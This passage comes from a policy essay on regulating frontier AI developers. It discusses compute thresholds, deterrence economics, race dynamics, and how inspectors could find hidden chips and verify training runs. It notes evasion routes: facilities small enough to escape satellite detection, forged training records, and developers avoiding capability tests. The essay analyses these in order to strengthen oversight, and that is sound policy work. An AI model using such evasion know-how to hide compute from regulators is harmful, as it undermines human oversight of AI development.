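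A factor near 10 a year seems a reasonable guess for developers who are catching up, but a legislator would be unwise to rely on it. If a model needed 10^26 FLOP for some ability when California enacted its law, a developer could reach the same ability with 10^25 FLOP by late 2027 at a factor of 3, by September 2026 at 10, and by April 2026 at 60. Heim and Koessler also cite a doubling every 2.1 years in the computation a dollar buys. Even at a factor of 3, the two trends together would cut the cost of an ability from $70 million to about $4 million in two years.

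The largest training runs keep growing, so more models cross any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. Its median forecast was 77 by the end of 2026 and 165 by the end of 2028. For models above 10^26 FLOP, it was 24 and 81 by the same dates. A fixed threshold therefore covers more developers over time, including some well behind the frontier. It also leaves out models that use less compute to reach abilities that once required a run above the threshold.

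### What training compute leaves out

The largest omission is the computation a model uses when it runs. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has longer to work. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a much smaller version, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. A company can also run hundreds of small models together on one task. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold difference would move a model from California's threshold to well below Europe's.

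*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes one remedy, which is to score models by a weighted sum of two logarithms, one of the compute used to train the model and one of the compute used to run it. But a finished model has no single figure for the compute used to run it, because customers decide how long it works on each problem and may change that over time. A regulator would have to set a standard amount in advance, and a developer could comply with that standard even if its customers used far more.

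Regulators could instead attach duties to the use of AI models. *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of doing so, such as monitoring requests or verifying which model a provider is running, and finds that the technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. But the methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. None was rated adequate against a capable state, and they mostly can't be applied to people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring a training run does.

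Both California and Europe count the compute used for training after pre-training. Heim and Koessler had advised against including it, because it usually came to about 1 per cent of pre-training compute and developers repeat it constantly. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a model's abilities may increase sharply while its official total barely changes.

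The compute total depends on what officials decide to include. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should cover compute used to generate artificial training data, or runs that fail and restart, and what to do about models that keep learning after release. The European recital on the subject includes compute used to generate artificial data. California's definition, as AGORA reproduces it, lists the original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications but does not mention artificial data, so the same model could have a different official total in each place.

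Distillation widens the gap further. Epoch AI's essay cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. New York's law as first enacted tried to address this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. The final version instead follows California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's definition has no explicit provision for distillation.

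A model takes the same compute to train whether or not it is released, but rules differ on whether they cover developers that use their models only internally. California covers a developer from the moment it starts a large enough training run. New York's law applies to developers who make their models available in the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that used its best model only internally and sold nothing in New York would seem to fall outside that law. *Beyond Training* cites a legal analysis that the European Act covers most AI systems in internal use, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail what the duties require while such a system is running.

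### Tests based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The duties would apply to everything the company does at the frontier, including how it protects its research secrets and screens its staff. No one would have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. They argue that such a trigger would need fewer revisions, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

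A developer that wanted to avoid the rule might divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few developers at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. This is convincing for a company like OpenAI or Google. A developer that can stay below the spending threshold without dividing its spending is a harder case. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $1 billion pays for 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so a company could train one such model, spend several times as much again on staff and experiments, and remain below the threshold.

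A spending test would also miss developers well behind the frontier if dangerous abilities spread to them, and the two authors admit that they have no very good answer to this. They do mention triggers that combine a company's spending with the compute of its largest model. A rule that covered any developer meeting either condition would at least include the company with a single very large run.

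Revenue is easier to check than research spending, since accountants and tax authorities already examine it. It shows which developers can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. California uses revenue only to divide covered developers into two tiers, and it counts the revenue of affiliated companies together. New York originally defined large developers by their spending on compute, more than $100 million in total, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a later amendment substituted California's revenue test of $500 million. The change excluded laboratories that train frontier models with investors' money before they have sold anything. In California, such a laboratory must still publish what a California Assembly analysis calls a high-level transparency report, but it need not write a safety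 framework.

### Tests based on what a model can do

The most direct test would be whether a model can do something dangerous, and European law uses this test in principle. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model falls into the stricter category if it has "high impact capabilities", and passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has them. A provider above the threshold may try to show that its model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the stricter category, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, the quality of its data and its compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*).

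The threshold therefore determines who bears the burden of proof. The developer of a model above it must persuade the Commission that the model is safe enough to leave out. If a model is below the threshold, the Commission must first learn that it exists and is capable, and then show that it belongs in the stricter category. The Commission could use this power to bring in a model like V3.2-Exp, which no compute threshold now in force would cover.

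A rule that relied only on a capability test to decide which developers it covers would be much easier for an unwilling developer to evade. The developer runs most of the tests and knows its model best. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings legal duties, companies have a reason not to look for one. Heim and Koessler add that a developer may be able to change a benchmark score while barely changing what the model can do. The test also comes late, since some dangers arise during training, when abilities are hardest to measure. Capability tests are more useful for deciding what a developer must do once a rule covers it.

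### Thresholds that an agency can revise

If a fixed threshold becomes outdated, an agency could keep updating it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The consolidated text of July 2026 still had the original threshold of 10^25. In California, the legislature decides whether to change the definitions. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, and must favour definitions that developers can apply early and outsiders can verify. An amendment to SB 1047 would have let a state agency itself change the definition from 2027, according to the California Assembly analysis of that bill.

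An agency with this power could prevent developers from staying permanently just below a known threshold. It would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold, and Heim and Koessler see good reasons for both. If the purpose is to watch the most advanced models, the threshold should rise with them. If the purpose is to cover any model with a certain dangerous ability, it must fall as methods improve. Dividing Europe's threshold by 3 each year over the two years to July 2026 would have lowered it to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, low enough to include Qwen3-8B, a small model that few people would call frontier. Dividing it by 10 each year would have lowered it to 10^23 FLOP, a run costing about $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices.

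California's law serves the second purpose, since it directs the department to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier. This keeps the burden on a few rich companies, but each increase in the threshold may exempt developers whose models are as capable as before. The choice is as much political as technical, which is a fair argument for leaving it to elected legislators. But legislators act slowly, and at a rate of tenfold a year, a two-year delay allows a hundredfold change.

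### Using the threshold only to decide whom to examine

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by proposing that compute serve only as an "initial filter". Regulators should use it to decide which developers to look at, and closer evaluation should then determine what those developers must do. A crude threshold matters less when the rule demands little of the developers above it. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency begins some risk assessments by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in detail only if it does.

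This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models. A company that files an unnecessary report loses some staff time, and in Europe it can contest its classification. The answer is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because closer evaluation can correct a mistake only if someone carries it out. Europe can designate smaller models, which helps with this problem, but California and New York have no equivalent power.

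The argument also does not carry over to a treaty that bans training above a certain amount of compute. Under such a treaty, compute alone would determine what a developer may build, and no later evaluation could exempt a harmless model. Heim and Koessler's own principle, that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, would favour a limit near 10^27 FLOP. But a limit that high would leave out nearly every model in this section, including those whose developers had learned to get more capability from less compute.

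## Why some developers break or avoid the rules

A compute threshold determines which developers have duties, but those developers still choose whether to comply. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to benefit more from it than from the best lawful use of the same time and money. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery and murder, so it is easy to apply to companies.

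### When breaking a rule pays

Let G be what a developer gains by breaking a rule, F the penalty, and p the detection probability (the chance that someone discovers the violation, assuming that punishment then follows). A developer that cares only about the average result gains by violating the rule when

G > p × F

Suppose a company with $60 billion of yearly revenue must wait before releasing a model, and would gain $450 million by skipping the delay. That is less than three days' revenue. If the fine is $1 million, the company comes out $449 million ahead even when discovery is certain. A fine of 3 per cent of revenue is $1.8 billion, and it deters the company only if p exceeds

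450 million / 1.8 billion = 25%

The maximum fines in California and Europe are roughly these two sizes. But regulators rarely have to impose the maximum, so a company will consider the fine it is likely to receive. If it expects a fine of $600 million, the probability of detection, p, must exceed 75 per cent to deter it. If it expects less than $450 million, the fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

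F is zero for a developer that lawfully stays outside a rule. The developer weighs the gain only against what it must do to stay outside, such as build a smaller model or give up a market.

The formula treats detection and punishment as interchangeable. One chance in ten of a $4.5 billion fine costs a company the same on average as one chance in two of a $900 million fine. The first is much cheaper for a government, because inspectors cost money and a fine only moves money from one party to another. Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few. Offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of being caught than to the severity of the punishment, and he cited two studies of seven American felonies whose results were consistent with this. A start-up whose investors accept a high chance of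 failure in return for a small chance of dominating the market may also like risk, though evidence about felons is a poor guide to AI companies.

A company caught breaking a rule can lose much more than the fine if customers leave. If exposure would also drive away customers worth $600 million in profit, the company in the example would gain from the violation only if the chance of detection were below 75 per cent, even with a fine of only $1 million. With the larger fine, that threshold falls from 25 to about 19 per cent. It is uncertain how strongly customers would react to a violation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that drug companies compete intensely but rarely cut corners on safety, because regulators require extensive testing before sale, harmful products bring huge liability, and doctors and patients prefer proven medicines. Buyers of AI, by contrast, struggle to judge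 how safe a model is and may care more about what it can do.

Personal liability matters because the people who decide to break a rule do not usually pay the company's fine. An executive might even earn a bonus for an early release. British financial law already lets the authorities fine senior managers, ban them from the industry and, in extreme cases, seek prison sentences. Staff can also make a violation harder to carry out. Engineers who refuse to skip a test reduce the gain even if nobody outside finds out, and those who report it increase p. Staff resistance probably restrains a large company more than a small team whose members all want to go ahead.

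### Developers who cannot pay

A fine larger than a developer's assets deters no more than a fine equal to them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. In the deterrence condition, F is therefore the smaller of the fine and the developer's assets. If a start-up with $2 million would gain $1 million from a violation, p must exceed 50 per cent to deter it, whether the law sets the fine at $2 million or $200 million.

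Limited assets also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Shavell compared strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause, with negligence, under which they pay only if they failed to take proper care. Suppose a developer with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm, and a precaution that takes $2,000 worth of effort would cut the chance of that harm from 10 to 5 per cent. The developer ought to take the precaution, because it would save the victims $5,000 on average.

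- Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer only 5 per cent of $30,000, or $1,500. The developer skips it.
- Under negligence, the precaution removes the liability altogether. It saves 10 per cent of $30,000, or $3,000, and the developer takes it.

If the developer had less than $20,000, it would skip the precaution under either rule. A clear duty, with protection for those who follow it, should therefore lead more small developers to take precautions than the threat of large damages would, but it will not work on the poorest.

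Large companies have the same problem with very large disasters. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. An AI company with $60 billion of revenue could probably pay for a billion dollars of damage, the threshold for catastrophe in the American bills, but not for a pandemic.

Shavell considered several remedies and found drawbacks in all of them. Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay for the average harm in advance, through the premium. But if the insurer cannot see how careful the developer is, a fully insured developer has no financial reason to be careful. This would be a serious problem for AI, since even regulators rely on the compute figures that developers report. A law could instead require minimum assets, but this would shut out some developers who could pay for the average harm.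 In Shavell's example, the owner of a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000 must have $2 million in assets.

Courts can also hold someone richer responsible, such as a parent company that put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets. This works if the richer party can control what the developer does. A company that rents out chips might have that control, though it sees much less of the project than a parent company does. Shavell's remaining options are direct safety rules and prison. Prison can deter people with no money to lose, but it is expensive for the public. Both options still require someone to find the violation.

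### Competition between developers

A rival can turn a short delay into a lasting loss of customers, which increases the gain from breaking a rule. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. They assumed the following:

- Each of n teams has an ability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ.
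- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution costs some speed.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The authors call e enmity. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

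In the simplest version, no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival succeed, so the team gains ε × s × e / μ on average. But it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

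s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win anyway and has less to lose by cutting precautions.

The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to a case where e is 1 and μ is 2. Here the largest possible difference in ability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
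|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's ability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing about rivals increases the danger because the leading team can work out exactly how much safety it has to give up. If it is 0.3 ahead of the second team, it sets its safety at 0.3, which keeps it in front even if the second team drops every precaution. When the two best teams are almost level, the leader gives up nearly all its safety.

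Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than precautions. In that case only weak teams cut back on precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Less enmity between teams always reduces the risk. In the table's case, halving it would cut the risk with five ignorant teams from 60 to 20 per cent.

The model has no regulator and no penalties. It explains why a developer might want to break a safety rule, but it cannot predict how many would. It also assumes that teams choose their safety level once and that only one team can win. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also assumes a single winner and expects stronger pressure to cut corners than in the car or chemical industries. If several companies can prosper, a team loses less by coming second.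 The paper presenting the model also mentions other possible refinements, such as rough knowledge of rivals' abilities and levels of enmity that vary between teams.

In a newer model, several companies can survive the race while competing for a prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three companies from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. These numbers describe a scenario, since Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until the model produced the assumed racing speed.

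The difference arises because each company keeps the whole benefit of arriving early but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. If all three promised to slow down, each would still gain by speeding up again, so the promise would not hold without enforcement. Gan concludes that the White House Accord would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed. Safety duties alone would also achieve less than they appear to. When every company in the model raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the companies also raise the share used for research from 50 to 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 per cent.

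Gan's work also casts doubt on whether secrecy makes a race safer. In his model, if every company published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, companies publish late or selectively, and foreign rivals read what they publish. He also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their abilities are hidden. A regulator might get some of the benefits of openness with less danger by letting companies confirm that rivals are obeying a rule without revealing exactly who is ahead.

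Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. Their 338 participants played in pairs and chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move also paid more, but each one raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe move. They chose it more often after their opponent had chosen it and when they were falling behind.

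The setback works much like an expected penalty, so the experiment suggests that a tougher penalty may deter less than the formula predicts when a rival is already cutting corners. This is only a hint, because the analysis of rivals came after the planned comparison of risk levels found no effect. Players in a short game also have no lawyers, staff or customers.

### When one developer is enough

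Some people would go beyond a limit even with no rival to beat or profit to make, because they believe it would do more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that well-meaning people will take a harmful step too often if each can take it alone. Everyone estimates the step's value with some error, and it takes only the most optimistic person to act. In a larger group, that person's estimate is usually further from the truth. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

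Let q be the chance that any one actor wrongly decides to go ahead. If N actors decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N

If each actor independently has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 40 per cent with 10 actors and over 99 per cent with 100. If enforcement deters four-fifths of those who would have gone ahead, each actor's chance falls to 1 per cent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 10 per cent with 10 actors, but still 63 per cent with 100. A limit that works on a few frontier companies may therefore fail once many groups can afford the same training run.

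The formula assumes that the actors' errors are independent, but often they are not. Developers read the same papers, hire from one another and use similar tests. If 100 developers fall into ten groups whose members always reach the same decision, they make only ten separate decisions, and the chance falls back to 40 per cent. If all 100 think alike, the chance is 5 per cent, but if one goes ahead, they all do. The actors may also differ in how likely they are to act, so one very determined developer can matter more than dozens of cautious ones.

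The argument applies best to steps that nobody can undo, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights, and less well to training, where a regulator may still have time to intervene.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence and reasoning. If they cannot, each should act only when the expected benefit is well above zero. In their example, where both the true values and the errors follow a standard bell curve, the best cut-off is about half a typical error for two actors and one typical error for four. The advice depends on people realising that others face the same choice.

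Caution has drawbacks too, because a lone actor is sometimes right. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. It can be shown mathematically that independent decisions favour action, but this does not settle whether a particular limit is worth obeying. The bias can also favour inaction, since the most pessimistic member can block a good agreement that needs everyone's consent.

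### Motives other than profit

Many small projects are probably run out of curiosity, by people who fine-tune a published model to learn how it works. They have little money to gain or lose, so even a modest chance of trouble may deter them, and many would be satisfied with a lawful way to run the same experiment.

Independent safety researchers have a stronger reason to break the rules, because they may need to alter a model or study a dangerous ability to find out whether a company's safeguards work. A penalty that deters them also reduces what the public knows about the danger. Regulators can avoid this by giving these researchers authorised access, as long as the process is fast enough and doesn't let companies choose only sympathetic researchers.

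People who distrust the rule-maker are harder to deter. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy let a small security elite decide policy without public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it, although they recognised that this might help other countries to build one. They did not try to avoid detection, since publicity was part of the purpose. Someone with this motive may even take a larger fine as confirmation that the authorities have something to hide. Rule-makers might persuade more of these people by giving their reasons openly and providing a fair way to challenge the rule.

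National rivalry can override even a strong personal objection. Bostrom and colleagues recount that the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion, and vowed to tell nobody. When war began, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. A developer motivated by national rivalry may also have its government's support, in which case F is zero or the state may pay it to continue.

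*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a greater than 10% chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival. It adds that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) counters this argument by noting that some Chinese analysts fear their country's binding rules on generative AI may slow domestic companies more than Western ones. This is a good answer to the claim that Chinese developers face no constraints, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about a race to build the most powerful model, because those rules do not limit the size of training runs.

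### Rewards for complying

In Becker's theory, people compare a violation with their best lawful alternative, so governments can also reduce violations by making compliance more profitable. Suppose the company with $60 billion of revenue could win public contracts worth $200 million in profit. If it loses them only when it is caught breaking a rule, the loss adds to the fine, and the detection probability needed to deter the company falls from 25 to 22.5 per cent. If it must prove compliance before it receives the contracts, a violation costs it the $200 million whether or not it is caught. Its net gain from the violation is then $250 million, and a detection probability of about 14 per cent is enough to deter it. The second arrangement is better, but it requires a reliable way to prove compliance.

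The best evidence concerns market access. If the same company earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe, a two-week suspension there would cost it about $460 million in sales. The American companies that signed the European code's safety chapter accepted stricter duties than they have at home, which shows that they want to stay in the market but not that they follow every provision. Anthropic's commitments to the Commerce Department during the June 2026 restrictions are similar evidence. A small country has less influence, since a company may leave if complying costs more than it earns there. A developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose.

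Access to chips could be a powerful reward for anyone who needs thousands of them for months, but it would mean little to someone who needs only a few. Existing export rules are based mainly on who the buyer is and where the chips will go, so they provide little evidence on whether developers would follow safety rules to get more chips.

The case for liability protection comes mostly from theory. Shavell's comparison suggests that people take more care when doing so frees them from liability altogether, but developers with almost no assets have little to protect. The standard for earning protection must also be demanding. In California, developers write their own safety frameworks, so protecting a company for following its framework could reward it for promising very little.

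Governments already make builders and defence suppliers meet safety standards before they bid for public contracts, so the method is practical. Its effect on AI developers is harder to predict. A company that hopes to sell to the army has a strong reason to qualify, but a company with mostly private customers may decide that it gains more from releasing early than from public contracts.

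## How hidden chips and training runs can be found

The deterrence examples so far took the detection probability as given. In practice, it depends on whether inspectors can find the chips that a developer uses and work out what they did. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide this work into three tasks:

- keep newly made AI chips inside a monitored system;
- find existing chips that are outside it;
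- check that nobody misuses the monitored chips.

A failure at any one of these tasks can undermine the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a violator will choose the route where discovery is least likely, so the whole system is about as good as its weakest part. The paper covers international agreements, but a national regulator faces the same tasks on a smaller scale. Suppose inspectors would catch nine in ten violations on monitored chips but find only one hidden facility in five. A careful violator would use a hidden facility, and the detection probability would be 20 per cent, which is too low to deter the company in the earlier example, even with a $1.8 billion fine.

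### Tracking new chips

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the equipment and memory they need. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms make this high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Inspectors would therefore have few factories to watch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) counts fewer than two dozen plants in the world that could make chips with circuits fine enough for efficient AI training.

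Shavit suggests tracking chips from the factory onwards. Cameras on the key machines would show how many silicon wafers a plant produces. The wafers go to other plants, which cut them into chips and package them. There are more of these plants, so each transfer would need a record, and the last recorded holder would be responsible for any missing chips. When a chip reached its buyer, its identification number would go into a directory of owners. Owners would have to report sales and losses, and inspectors would check the directory by asking to see chips chosen at random.

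Tracking chips mainly requires the cooperation of the manufacturers and their governments. If a country that buys chips refused to admit inspectors, the manufacturers could stop supplying it. Koopmanschap and Barten would prohibit by default any transfer outside the tracking system and halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They think this would work at almost any compute threshold because it follows each chip individually, although small quantities are easier to lose in transit.

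Koopmanschap and Barten also expect secret factories for frontier chips to remain infeasible for some years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns, however, that the period in which so few firms control production is getting shorter, while some of the necessary technology is years away. Koopmanschap and Barten also set aside legal and commercial obstacles, which could be serious for a system that asks companies to turn away customers.

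### Finding chips outside the system

Tracking cannot account for chips that manufacturers sold before it began. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and it traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 per cent, to an owner. About 1.1 million of the rest are attributed to China, and 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use Epoch AI's estimate, think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

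That gives a rough but very high upper limit on the size of a hidden facility. If the missing chips were as fast as H100s, they would be enough for about 60 training runs like that of Llama 3.1 405B at once. Knowing who owns the chips also does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house only 15 per cent of the world total, though it looked only for large ones.

Inspectors can also look for the buildings that house the chips. AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn it into heat, so a large facility needs distinctive cooling equipment. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of three sizes of facility with the time each would need for a training run if its chips ran at the speed Meta achieved.

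| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |

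A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually be identified in satellite images. It fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and its cooling towers stand out because American buildings of that size rarely have them. A facility with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

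Stricter limits are therefore easier to break in secret. Exceeding California's threshold within a year takes about 8,000 H100-equivalents, which would be hard to hide. The strictest treaty proposal would ban runs that about 80 chips could finish in a year. Even a fixed limit on abilities becomes harder to enforce as methods improve. If the compute required falls tenfold a year, an ability that needs a 10,000-chip facility today will need a 1,000-chip one next year.

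The evidence for the 10 MW boundary is thin. It comes from one program, which Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to find data centres in satellite images. The program detected every facility in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four misses are too few to establish exactly where detection fails, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or a good intelligence agency, might find smaller sites. A program that also flags many buildings that are not data centres would be of limited use, since someone has to check each one.

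Deliberate concealment would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be hard to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000. They call this part of their analysis under-investigated. They also leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors, so their estimates do not cover every machine that could train a model.

Electricity records can also help reveal an AI facility, because it draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. A utility would notice a 10 MW facility, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines would also stand out, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A 100 kW facility would be lost among millions of business customers. Satellites need no permission, but aircraft need access to a country's airspace, and power records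 need the cooperation of utilities. The clues are more useful together, since a building that looks ordinary but draws a steady 10 MW would be worth inspecting.

Sites are even harder to find by their size when training is spread over many small ones. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend focusing on chips instead of buildings in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about as much power as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to reveal a secret site. Searching for data centres would also turn up many that have no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

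### Checking a declared training run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips did. Shavit proposed a method that relies on hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. The check would go as follows:

1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software copies the part of the model's weights that is in its memory. It stores a hash of this snapshot where the owner cannot alter it, and the owner keeps the snapshot itself.
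2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run: its settings, the training data in order, and complete copies of the weights at regular intervals. It gives the inspector hashes of this record, so it cannot change the record later without being caught.
3. The inspector chooses chips at random from the directory of owners, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the stored hashes.
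4. The developer must show which recorded training run produced each snapshot.
5. The inspector repeats a few short stretches of that run. Starting from one saved copy of the weights, the inspector trains on the recorded data and checks that the result is close to the next saved copy. It will not be identical, because chips introduce tiny random differences.
6. If the record seems genuine, the inspector uses it to check the rules, for example by adding up the training compute, searching the data for banned material or testing the finished model.

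The repeated training and the final tests run on a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The inspector learns whether the developer passed but does not see its weights or data. A developer that refuses to take part gives the inspector reason to suspect it, as a company does when it refuses a financial audit.

The inspector does not need to examine every chip. Suppose a forbidden run uses a fraction q of a company's chips, and each of those has a chance r of holding a recent snapshot. A randomly chosen chip then exposes the run with probability q × r. To catch the run with probability p, the inspector must examine

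s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q × r)

chips. In Shavit's example, a chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average and the inspector looks back over 30 days, so r is about 95 per cent. A run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 4,000 H100s for a year at their full rated speed. If the company owns 100,000, q is 4 per cent, and about 60 chips a year are enough for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. For a run of 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the number rises to about 3,000.

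With these figures, detection is guaranteed only for runs that reach twice the limit, since a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not show a violation. Shavit also estimated that checking 10 million chips worldwide for runs of about 10^25 FLOP would take some 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had in 2021.

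The method has a serious gap at step 5 because nobody has a proven way to tell a genuine training record from a carefully forged one. Researchers have already defeated earlier versions of the test. Inspectors could make forgery riskier by keeping some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

Shavit also found no reliable way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy work, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this, owners would have to exempt some chips, and the check would cover only the chips they submitted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly notes that checks of known chips cannot stop research in small secret data centres. But it argues that these checks would still help, because people who made discoveries in secret would want to use them in the much larger monitored data centres.

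### What inspectors could use now

Shavit's method was a design, and later work has filled in only some of it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) still describes AI verification as a recently emerged research agenda. Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues consider the methods that rely on people the closest to ready, while those that rely on equipment could probably be defeated until much more research is done.

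| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and data centres | Could start within a year | Relies on honest declarations unless inspectors check them |
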